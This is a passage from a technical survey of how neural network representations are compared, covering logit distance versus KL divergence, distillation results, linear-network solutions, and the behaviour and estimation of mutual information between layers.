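| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
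| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The last column gives another measure of how much the outputs differ, explained below. KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 9,000 while the correlation stays near 0.001.

The same construction applies to training loss. If every training input has one correct label, the cross-entropy loss (the usual training objective for classifiers) of two networks can be arbitrarily close to zero while their last-layer representations are unrelated.

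### A pair of trained networks

The theorem shows that such networks exist, but training might never produce them. To see whether it does, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a last layer of only two units on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every network, but the positions of others varied. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

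The two networks' outputs are hard to accept as close in KL divergence, as the paper describes them, because the divergence was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other. A network that gave a probability of 0.32 to every label the other was certain of would have a divergence of 1.13. With ten classes, even a uniform guess is never more than 2.30 nats from any other distribution. The pair is good evidence that networks with equal losses can arrange their classes differently, but it doesn't test what happens when KL divergence is small. The two-unit layer also makes rearrangements more likely, because ten clusters around a circle can have only two neighbours each. In a layer with hundreds of units, many more classes can be close to one another.

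### Distances that take unlikely outputs into account

KL divergence weights the log ratio for each output by that output's probability. Suppose one classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is 0.0018 nats. If the two small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, it would be 0.0000018 nats, although the classifiers' probabilities for dog and truck would still differ by a factor of nine. The identifiability theorem depends on these ratios, because it recovers f(x) from differences between log probabilities, however small the probabilities are.

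The 2025 paper therefore introduces the log-likelihood variance distance. Let y₀ be a fixed reference output, and let ψ(y; p) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). For each output y, the distance compares the two networks' rescaled log probabilities:

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y|x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y|x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}.$$

The distance takes the largest such value, including the corresponding values for the reference output and for a version in which inputs and outputs are swapped. Two more terms, with a tiny weight (0.00001 in the experiments), compare the ψ values themselves and make the distance a proper metric. In the simulated pair, the distance stays at about 1.32 while KL divergence goes to zero.

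Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the distance between two networks' outputs is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of their M-dimensional representations, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. No two of their CIFAR-10 networks were close enough for the bound to be informative.

The distance was more useful for describing trained networks. The researchers trained 20 networks of each width, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, and kept those above 90% accuracy. Wider networks had closer outputs under the new distance, and their representations were more similar and varied less between training runs. This suggests that wide networks tend not to produce the rearrangements, at least on a simple task with two-dimensional representations.

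### Logit distance

The 2026 follow-up by Nielsen and colleagues uses a simpler measure. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits does not change its probabilities, so one first subtracts their mean for each input. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two networks' centred logits, the logit distance is the square root of

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2 .$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, the logit distance is 3.1, and it stays 3.1 when the small probabilities become a thousand times smaller.

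A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. Let μ₁ to μ_M be the non-zero eigenvalues, in decreasing order, of the covariance matrix of the first network's logits, and let ρ₁ to ρ_M be the canonical correlations between the two last layers, also in decreasing order. The central inequality is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-\rho_i^2)\,\mu_i\;\le\;d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 .$$

Every μᵢ is at least μ_M, and 1 − ρᵢ is never larger than 1 − ρᵢ². Dividing by Mμ_M therefore gives a lower limit on the mean canonical correlation:

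$$\bar\rho\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\,\mu_M}.$$

Whether a logit distance is small thus depends on how much the logits vary in their least variable direction. For the two networks that exchange cars and trucks, the squared logit distance is 2r² and both eigenvalues are r², so the lower limit is zero. This limit is uninformative but correct for every r, whereas one would infer growing agreement from the shrinking KL divergence.

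Two networks can have different probabilities even if their representations have a mean canonical correlation of 1 and their output vectors do too. The linear map between the output vectors might not compensate for the one between the representations. The paper therefore adds a second score, the linear identifiability dissimilarity, which uses the matrix A that the theorem would predict from the two sets of output vectors. The score is the root-mean-square distance between f(x) and A f′(x), taken over the inputs and over all the ways of choosing outputs from which to calculate A. Under slightly stronger conditions than the theorem's, it is zero exactly when the two networks have the same probabilities, and it is at most a constant times the logit distance. It has no upper limit and depends on the scale of f, so its values are not comparable across datasets.

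### How much a small KL divergence guarantees

Logit distance and KL divergence are related. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so networks with similar logits also have similar probabilities. The reverse holds only if no output is too unlikely. If both networks give every output a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

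In the proof, t = p/q is the ratio of the two probabilities of an output, and KL divergence is a sum of the non-negative terms q(t log t − t + 1). (log t)² is at most 4(log τ)² times t log t − t + 1, where τ is the smallest possible value of q. Replacing q with τ gives the division by τ.

The probabilities of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/50,000. For τ = 1/50,000, log τ is −10.8 and the factor is 4 × 117 × 50,000, or about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, the smallest in the simulation, would then allow a squared logit distance of up to about 2,300. To guarantee a squared distance of 1 or less, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.00000005 nats. In practice it would have to be far lower, because τ is 1/50,000 only if the model gives every token the same probability. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the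 factor is about 21 trillion.

A better proof could remove only part of this factor. Nielsen and colleagues give an example in which one network assigns two outcomes probabilities 2τ and 1 − 2τ, and another assigns them τ and 1 − τ. The logits differ by a fixed amount, but the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to τ, so any valid bound must grow at least as fast as 1/τ. The symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence does not help, because it shrinks at the same rate.

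### Distillation with KL divergence and with logits

If the theory matters in practice, a student network distilled by matching its teacher's logits should have representations more like the teacher's than a student distilled by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained with KL divergence to students trained to minimise the absolute (L1) or squared (L2) differences between their logits and the teacher's.

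They used three datasets. The synthetic one has points in a plane with seven labels, and its networks have a two-dimensional last layer. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and its networks have a 50-dimensional last layer. SUB consists of generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 marked attributes, such as a particular crest colour. For SUB the last layer has ten dimensions, and the teachers learned to represent both the class and the attribute. A linear probe then tested whether the attribute was still readable from the students' last layer. The results are averages over five teachers and five students per teacher:

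| Data | Network | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Linear identifiability dissimilarity | Attribute accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Teacher | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 99.9% | 0.580 | 49.5 | – |
| | L1 student | 99.9% | 0.999 | 1.44 | – |
| | L2 student | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 54.0% | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 48.0% | 0.515 | 87.6 | – |
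| | L1 student | 49.2% | 0.767 | 4.56 | – |
| | L2 student | 49.3% | 0.763 | 0.66 | – |
| SUB | Teacher | 91% | – | – | 92% |
| | KL student | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 | 6% |
| | L1 student | 92% | 0.99 | 10.0 | 75% |
| | L2 student | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 | 72% |

The most striking results are on SUB, where the KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers, but a linear probe recovered the attribute from them with accuracy near the 3% expected from guessing. Checking only class accuracy would have made the distillation look like a complete success. The logit students kept most of the attribute information. In a further test with student layers of two to ten dimensions, KL students soon matched the teacher's class accuracy but did badly on attributes at every size.

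A theoretical bound helps explain this. Suppose a linear probe followed by a softmax predicts an attribute from the teacher's last layer. The KL divergence between its predictions and those of the best such probe on the student is at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant depends on how the probe's weights combine the teacher's output vectors. Information about a crest colour can thus survive in the relative logits of bird classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and KL training penalises a student only slightly for failing to match those logits.

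The experiments are stronger evidence about KL divergence as a training loss than as a measure. On the synthetic data and SUB, the KL students had a higher KL divergence from the teacher than the logit students. They were also further from the teacher in logit distance, so some of the gap in similarity probably comes from their less successful training. A cleaner test would compare students with equal KL divergence from the teacher but different logit distances.

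Matching logits can also be a disadvantage. If the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, the student learns the noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, where most of the tens of thousands of outputs are unlikely in any given context.

### Where the guarantees stop

Like the identifiability theorem, these results cover only the last layer. Most also require both networks to have the same number of dimensions in that layer, although the inequality for canonical correlations has a version for different sizes. The requirement of more outputs than dimensions excludes many image classifiers. For instance, the standard ResNet18 has 512 units before its output, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The differences between ten output vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the representation can change in the other 503 without changing any probability.

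*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much hidden representations can vary when the outputs are the same, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output, with no nonlinear step. The paper describes every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a given training set.

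Some of these solutions differ only by an invertible linear map of the hidden layer, which W₂ undoes. But if the hidden layer has more units than the task needs, W₁ can pass on information irrelevant to the task, and W₂ can ignore it or cancel it out. The hidden representation can then be almost anything. In one example, the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, but its hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The representational similarity matrix reflects the elephant rather than the hierarchy. This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, because the output determines the whole hidden representation when the columns of W₂ are linearly independent.

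Solutions with small weights or activations are much more constrained. In the table below, H holds the hidden representations of the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

| Quantity the solution minimises, besides training error | Hidden similarity matrix | Kind of noise it resists best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Almost arbitrary | None in particular |
| ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary | Noise in the inputs |
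| ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the weights |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data | Both, if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance |

Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither restricts how that product is split between the two matrices. Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict it. For example, a network with one hidden unit that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 twice. If each weight has a small independent error of variance σ², the output for an input of 1 has a variance of about 100σ² in the first network and 2σ² in the second. Robustness to such errors rules out unnecessarily large activations, and the only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the hidden layer. Two networks that both minimise ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² for the same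 task therefore have a linear CKA of exactly 1.

Comparing representations from different kinds of solution can mislead. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden representation from another's, the score depended mainly on the kinds of solution compared and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Unconstrained representations contained extra information about the inputs, so they predicted others well even when the networks computed different functions, but constrained representations predicted unconstrained ones badly even when the function was the same.

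Nonlinear networks can also produce similar outputs from different representations. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels for the training set stayed the same, which is a looser requirement than keeping the same probabilities. But the researchers also altered the similarity matrix without changing the network's function at all, for example by adding hidden units that don't affect the output.

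Such networks are artificial, and ordinary training seems not to produce them. The MNIST network started from small random weights, and its similarity matrix clearly reflected the digit classes before the researchers altered it. In a test with eight such networks, versions with rescaled, duplicated or superfluous units had the same test error as the originals when there was almost no noise, but their error rose faster as the researchers added noise to the weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. If so, this would help explain why separately trained networks often have more similar representations than their shared outputs require.

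## What does mutual information between two representations measure?

Let X and Y be the rows of activations that two networks produce for the same randomly chosen input. Their joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of rows. The product of the marginals, which are the separate distributions of X and Y, gives the probability that each pair would have if X and Y were independent. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from this product:

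$$I(X;Y)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_XP_Y)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

The average $\mathbb E$ is over pairs drawn from the joint distribution. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only if they are independent. The two layers can have different widths and their units need not match, because both distributions are over pairs in which each network's representation has its own axes.

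The joint distribution records which activations belong to the same input, while densities fitted to each network separately do not. In toy network A, unit 1 is 2 for the cat and dog and −2 for the car and truck. The mutual information between this unit and an exact copy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the value of one determines the value of the other. If we swap the dog and truck rows in the copy, each of the four pairings of 2 and −2 occurs once. Knowing one value then doesn't help predict the other, so the mutual information is zero.

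The entropy H(X) is the average of −log p(x) and measures how uncertain X is. Mutual information can also be written in terms of entropies as I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is the uncertainty the two variables share.

### The Gaussian formula

If the activations of the two layers are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information depends only on their canonical correlations. A Gaussian with k dimensions and covariance Σ has entropy ½ log((2πe)ᵏ det Σ). For one unit from each network, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the determinant of the joint covariance matrix is σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²). *There and Back Again* (2026) shows that subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the two separate entropies cancels everything except the factor 1 − ρ², so the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²).

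For whole layers, an invertible linear map M of one layer adds log |det M| to that layer's entropy and the same amount to the joint entropy, so the mutual information does not change. We can therefore replace each layer's units with its canonical variables. These have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within a layer, and the i-th variable of one layer correlates only with the i-th of the other, at ρᵢ. The determinant of the joint covariance is then the product of the terms 1 − ρᵢ², and

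$$I(X;Y)=-\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

Huffmann and Mittelbach (2021), in *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors*, credit this result to Gelfand and Yaglom. It uses the same correlations as the mean canonical correlation but weights them very differently, as three hypothetical pairs of ten-unit layers show:

| Canonical correlations | Mean | Mutual information, nats |
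| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| One at 0.999, nine at 0 | 0.10 | 3.11 |
| One at 0.9999, nine at 0 | 0.10 | 4.26 |

One direction that matches almost perfectly adds more mutual information than ten that match moderately. Near ρ = 1, every tenfold reduction in 1 − ρ adds 1.15 nats, so the total can depend mainly on how little noise there is in the best-matched direction. This makes mutual information a reasonable measure of how precisely one layer predicts something about the other, but a misleading measure of how much of the two layers agrees.

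At ρ = 1 the formula gives infinity, a case that *A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) lists. Toy network A therefore has infinite Gaussian mutual information with B, C and D. Almost any two tables of random numbers with at least as many units as inputs also have infinite Gaussian mutual information, because their canonical correlations are all 1. The formula also misses nonlinear relations. If one unit's activation is Gaussian with mean zero and the other's is its square, the correlation and the formula's result are both zero, even though the first activation determines the second.

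### Invariance to any invertible map

Without the Gaussian assumption, mutual information also captures nonlinear relations. It stays the same under any invertible map of either representation, linear or not. *Estimating Mutual Information* proves this for smooth maps by a change of variables. A map that squeezes the space around x by some factor multiplies both the joint density p(x, y) and the marginal density p(x) by that factor. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore unchanged, and so is the mutual information, which is the average of that logarithm.

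Kornblith and colleagues conclude that mutual information is not useful for comparing representations. They argue that because both representations are functions of the same input, they cannot share more information than either has about the input. If every layer of a network is invertible, each layer retains all the information in the input, so the mutual information between any two layers, even the first and the last, equals the entropy of the input.

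Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, raise a related objection to using mutual information as a training objective. A good classifier should map each class to a compact cluster far from the others, so that a simple rule can separate the classes and small disturbances do not cause errors. An invertible map can scatter these clusters without changing the mutual information.

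### When every input has its own activations

The cost of this invariance is greatest in the usual experiment, where a researcher feeds n different inputs to two deterministic networks. Suppose each network gives every input a different row of activations. Each of the n observed pairs has probability 1/n, and so does each row within its own network. The logarithm in the definition is then log((1/n)/(1/n²)) = log n for every pair, and

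$$I(X;Y)=\log n .$$

The result depends only on the number of inputs, not on either network. For the four toy pictures it is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. It stays at 1.39 nats if we swap the dog and truck rows in one network's table, because each row of one table still goes with exactly one row of the other. The swap changed the result for unit 1 by itself only because that unit gives two pictures the same value. With 10,000 inputs the result is 9.21 nats for any two such networks, trained or untrained.

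Language models almost always meet the condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard Transformer gives different prompts different activations at the last token, with probability one over its random starting weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. It also shows that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move the weights onto the set where the distance is zero. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such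 as giving two tokens the same embedding or rounding the activations coarsely. So the mutual information between a trained language model and a randomly initialised one is exactly log n over n distinct prompts.

If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove this for the information between a network's input and any of its hidden layers, for almost every choice of weights, when the units use tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU activation functions. The information between layers of two different networks is usually infinite too. Their paired activations lie on a surface with no more dimensions than the input. If the two layers together have more units than the input has dimensions, the product of the marginals generally gives this surface zero probability, which makes the KL divergence that defines mutual information infinite. Ordinary ReLU units,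 which output zero whenever their input is negative, can map different inputs to the same output, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that the information between input and layer can then be finite. For a deterministic layer, this requires the activations to take only countably many distinct values.

### Bins, noise and the information bottleneck debate

Researchers have to discard some detail to get a result that depends on the network. They can bin the activations, which means dividing each unit's range into intervals and recording only which interval each activation falls in, or they can add random noise. Inputs with similar activations then become hard or impossible to tell apart, and the mutual information falls below its maximum by an amount that depends on the bin width or noise level.

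A long dispute about how networks learn depended on this choice. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network with tanh units on 4,096 binary inputs and used 30 bins per unit to estimate the mutual information between the input and each layer. This information rose and then fell during training. They called the fall compression and proposed that it explains why networks do well on new data. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units and 100 bins and found no compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

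Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in the original tanh network was fixed at ln 4,096 (about 8.3 nats) throughout training. The binned estimates approach this constant as the bins get narrower. The estimates fell during training because the network pulls inputs of the same class together, so more of them land in the same bin. The binned value therefore tracks how tightly the representations cluster.

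In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) repeated both experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins, and the estimates rose with the number of bins. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network gave a later layer more information about the label than an earlier one, which is impossible. The number of bins also limits the estimate, because d units with m bins each can distinguish at most mᵈ states. With 30 bins, the estimate for a layer of two units cannot exceed 2 ln 30, or 6.8 nats, even if the layer separates all 4,096 inputs.

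Lorenzen and colleagues then computed the information exactly by training networks whose activations take only 256 values each. Compression occurred in the output layer of both networks and in the last hidden layer of the tanh network, but not in the hidden layers of the ReLU network. The original finding was therefore not just an artefact of binning, but it does not hold for all networks. The exact method has a narrow range of use, because wider networks trained on handwritten digits separated nearly all the inputs even at this low precision, so the information in their hidden layers was again about log n. Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same in an image network with 10,000 inputs, where two bins per unit still gave about 9.21 nats for every layer throughout training.

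Adding noise is better justified than binning if the noise is part of how the network operates. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit. On handwritten digits, the network made 50 errors without noise, 50 and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1, and about 2,200 with 0.5. Mutual information in such a network is finite and roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. The amount of noise can determine whether mutual information falls during training. In an example with a single unit, it rose and then fell when the noise was small, but only rose when the noise was large, because large noise had blurred together from the start the inputs that training later merged.

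These experiments compare a network's input with its own layers, but comparisons between two networks have the same problem. Suppose two networks each have one unit, with identical Gaussian activations of variance 1, and a researcher adds independent noise to both. The mutual information is 1.96 nats with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.26 nats with 0.01. With fixed noise, mutual information is also no longer invariant to invertible maps, because stretching a representation makes its inputs easier to distinguish. The result then depends partly on the representations' geometry, at a scale set by the researcher's choice of noise level.

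### Matching single units

Individual units are a more favourable case, because many inputs can give one unit similar values. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks of the same design from different random starts and looked for units in one that corresponded to units in another. They recorded every unit's activations over a large set of photographs and computed the correlation between each unit of one network and each unit of the same layer in the other. They then matched each unit with its most correlated partner, and separately found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. In the first layer, the correlation with the best partner ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

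Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information to check whether correlation had missed nonlinear relations. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer did not change. They concluded that correlation, which is faster to compute, was adequate.

We would expect this agreement for jointly Gaussian units, because their mutual information, −½ log(1 − ρ²), increases with ρ², so both measures rank a unit's possible partners in the same order if we ignore the correlation's sign. The experiment suggests that real units are close enough to this case for mutual information to add little. But the eight best pairs are an easy test, since almost any measure would find two units with a correlation near 1. Matching single units also cannot show whether groups of units share information that no single pair does.

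### Information that a limited decoder can use

Another remedy is to leave the activations unchanged and restrict the methods used to extract information from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) motivates this with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but someone who cannot decrypt it learns nothing about them.

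Their definition starts with a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes x and returns a probability distribution f[x] for Y. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any allowed predictor achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information from X to Y, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$, is the amount by which this loss falls when the predictor sees X instead of nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², the share of Y's variance that linear regression on X explains. With restricted predictors, usable information depends on direction, since Y may be easy to predict from X but not the reverse. Computation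 can also increase usable information, as decryption does, whereas no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. Usable information therefore suits neural networks, whose later layers contain no more information about a label than the input does but make the label much easier to predict.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the idea to pairs of representations. They find the allowed map that best predicts one layer's activations from the other's, calculate the share of variance it explains, and do the same in the opposite direction. The score is the lower of the two values, so a layer that contains everything in the other, plus much else, does not count as equivalent to it.

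A larger set of allowed maps can only raise the score. The toy networks show how much depends on this choice:

| Compared with network A | Rotation, reflection and one scale factor | Any linear map | Any function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: units exchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: unit 2 stretched fourfold | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| A with the dog and truck rows exchanged | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |

In the last column, a lookup table can turn any set of four distinct rows into any other, so every pair gets a perfect score, just as every pair has a mutual information of log n. The other columns correspond to the stricter standards of sameness, but here the permitted changes are those the decoder can make.

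Almudévar and Ortega tested whether familiar scores behave like usable information under the matching restriction. They trained or collected 58 image networks and made 12,459 comparisons between layers. For the simplest type of network in the set, they compared several scores with the version of usable information that allows rotation and one scale factor. The correlation was strong for CKA (R² = 0.937) and for representational similarity analysis, which compares the rank order of distances between inputs (R² = 0.912). It was weaker for the method of Raghu and colleagues, which discards directions with little variance (R² = 0.650). CKA is thus a good stand-in for usable information in these networks, but the correlation does not prove that the two are equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers, compared only networks of the same general type, and included no Transformers.

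*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives the connection a firmer mathematical basis for linear decoders. It considers training a decoder on each network to predict the same target from the same inputs, then measures how well the two decoders' outputs agree. Several common similarity scores are averages of this agreement over many random targets, and they differ in how strongly they penalise large decoder weights. Because the averaging treats all patterns over the inputs alike, a high score does not guarantee agreement about a particular target, such as whether a picture shows an animal.

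### Noisy and clustered representations

Mutual information is easier to interpret when a representation merges inputs. The simplest example is a clustering, which assigns each input to one group. Normalised mutual information divides I(U;V), the information that two clusterings U and V share, by the geometric mean of their entropies. It is 1 for identical clusterings. If U puts each of the four toy pictures in its own group and V separates only animals from vehicles, the shared information is ln 2, the entropies are ln 4 and ln 2, and the score is 0.71. The variation of information, H(U) + H(V) − 2I(U;V), measures the information that the two clusterings do not share. It is ln 2 in this example and zero for identical clusterings.

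Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, extend both scores to networks with random activity, such as variational autoencoders. Where the distributions for two inputs overlap, the network only partly distinguishes them, so the code acts as a soft clustering. The ordinary formulas do not work here because the entropy of a noisy code includes the noise, which would give two identical encoders a score below 1. Murphy and colleagues therefore replace H(U) with I(U;U′), where U′ is a second independent draw from the same encoder for the same input:

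$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}} .$$

Because the noise is now part of the network, the researcher doesn't have to choose a bin width. In a test with nine artificial codes for 64 points, three codes arranged the points along differently shaped curves but conveyed similar information. The new scores showed this similarity, but linear CKA and the distance of Duong and colleagues did not, because no simple transformation connects the curves.

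Murphy and colleagues also compared individual dimensions of the codes across 50 autoencoders trained from different random starts on pictures of cars. Seven combinations of information recurred throughout the set, some mixing the car's appearance with the camera's position. Scores that compare each dimension with a human label, such as the camera angle, would not reveal that consistency.

The log n problem returns when the noise is too small. On the same set of almost 18,000 car pictures, most of the complete codes separated every image, which made their information content "trivially similar". On another set of images, none of the codes contained more than about 80% of the available information, and the similarity between training runs varied with the training method and its settings. The score is therefore informative only when the codes are noisy enough that some inputs can't be told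 apart, and the noise depends on how strongly training penalises detailed codes.

A final experiment shows why normalisation matters. Murphy and colleagues trained several autoencoders to represent hue, which is circular, with a single number, so each code had to break the colour circle somewhere. They then optimised a two-dimensional code to be as similar as possible to all of them. When they measured similarity with either of the new scores, the combined code recovered the circle more closely as they added autoencoders. When they used raw mutual information, the colours scattered until none overlapped, because a code that separates every input already shares as much information with the others as it can.

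## How well can mutual information be estimated from activations?

The mutual information between two deterministic networks is usually log n or infinite, whatever the networks have learned. Between noisy networks, it can have a finite value that depends on what they represent, but a researcher has to estimate that value from n paired rows of activations without knowing the distributions that produced them. The common estimators make different errors, and most of them fail when the true value is large.

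### Binning and nearest neighbours

The simplest method is to bin both networks' activations. If n(i,j) inputs fall in bin i of the first network and bin j of the second, and nₓ(i) and n_y(j) are the totals for each network separately, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n(i,j)}{n}\log\frac{n\cdot n(i,j)}{n_x(i)\,n_y(j)}.$$

*Estimating Mutual Information* describes two sources of error in binned estimates. Binning ignores differences between inputs that fall in the same bin, which lowers the estimate. The probabilities are also approximated from counts, which raises the estimate on average. For two unrelated units with ten bins each and 1,000 inputs, this second error is about 0.04 nats. It grows quickly with the number of units, because five units with ten bins each have 100,000 joint bins. If each network's activations spread evenly over that many bins, nearly every one of the 1,000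 inputs has its own bin in both networks. The estimate is then about 6.9 nats (ln 1,000), even if the networks are unrelated.

In the same paper, Kraskov and colleagues propose an estimator without fixed bins. It takes each input in turn and treats its distance to any other input as the larger of their distances in the two networks. By that measure it finds the input's kth nearest neighbour, at some distance r. It then counts how many inputs are closer than r in the first network alone (nₓ) and in the second alone (n_y). The estimate averages over all inputs:

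$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle .$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the networks are unrelated, inputs that are close together in one are usually far apart in the other, so r is large and both counts are high. If the networks agree closely, the counts are low and the estimate is high.

The derivation assumes that the probability density is constant in the small region around each input. In Kraskov and colleagues' tests, the estimate averaged zero for independent variables, although they had no proof that it always would. When variables are strongly related, the points in each region lie along a thin ridge, so the assumption fails and the estimate is too low. The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(n) − ψ(k), because each count is at least k − 1. This ceiling is 7.51 nats for 1,024 inputs and k = 1. Gao,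 Ver Steeg and Galstyan derive a similar ceiling for a variant of the estimator in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014), and conclude that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Their correction fits a rotated box to each point's neighbours, which removes the ceiling but assumes that the relation is locally linear.

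Estimation gets harder with more units. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the known upper bound on the estimator's bias shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/(dₓ + d_y), where n is the number of inputs and dₓ and d_y are the numbers of units. Halving this bound takes four times as many inputs for two single units and about a million times as many for two ten-unit layers.

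### Two neural bounds

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network called a critic, which gives each pair of rows a score T(x,y). Training maximises the right-hand side of

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{paired}}[T]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Mutual information can be estimated by training a critic T, a function that scores pairs of activation rows x and y, to maximize the right side of the Donsker-Varadhan bound, I(X;Y) ≥ E_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)] − log E_{p(x)p(y)}[e^{T(x,y)}]. The first average is over pairs of rows from the same input, and the second is over pairs from different inputs. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), plus any constant. In practice the critic may not learn this function, which makes the estimate too low.

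The second average can instead make the estimate too high. Because it is an average of exponentials, a few very rare mismatched pairs can dominate it. If the true value is 20 nats, the mismatched pairs that contribute most to the average occur only a few times in a billion. A sample of 1,024 inputs provides about a million mismatched pairs and probably contains none of these. The log term is then too small, and the estimate can exceed the true value that it is supposed to bound from below. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) also finds that MINE varies widely between small batches. The number of units affects how hard the critic is to train, although it does not appear in MINE's formula.

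InfoNCE, a contrastive bound, sets the critic a matching task. For each xᵢ in a batch of K pairs, it compares the score of the true partner yᵢ with the scores of all K candidates:

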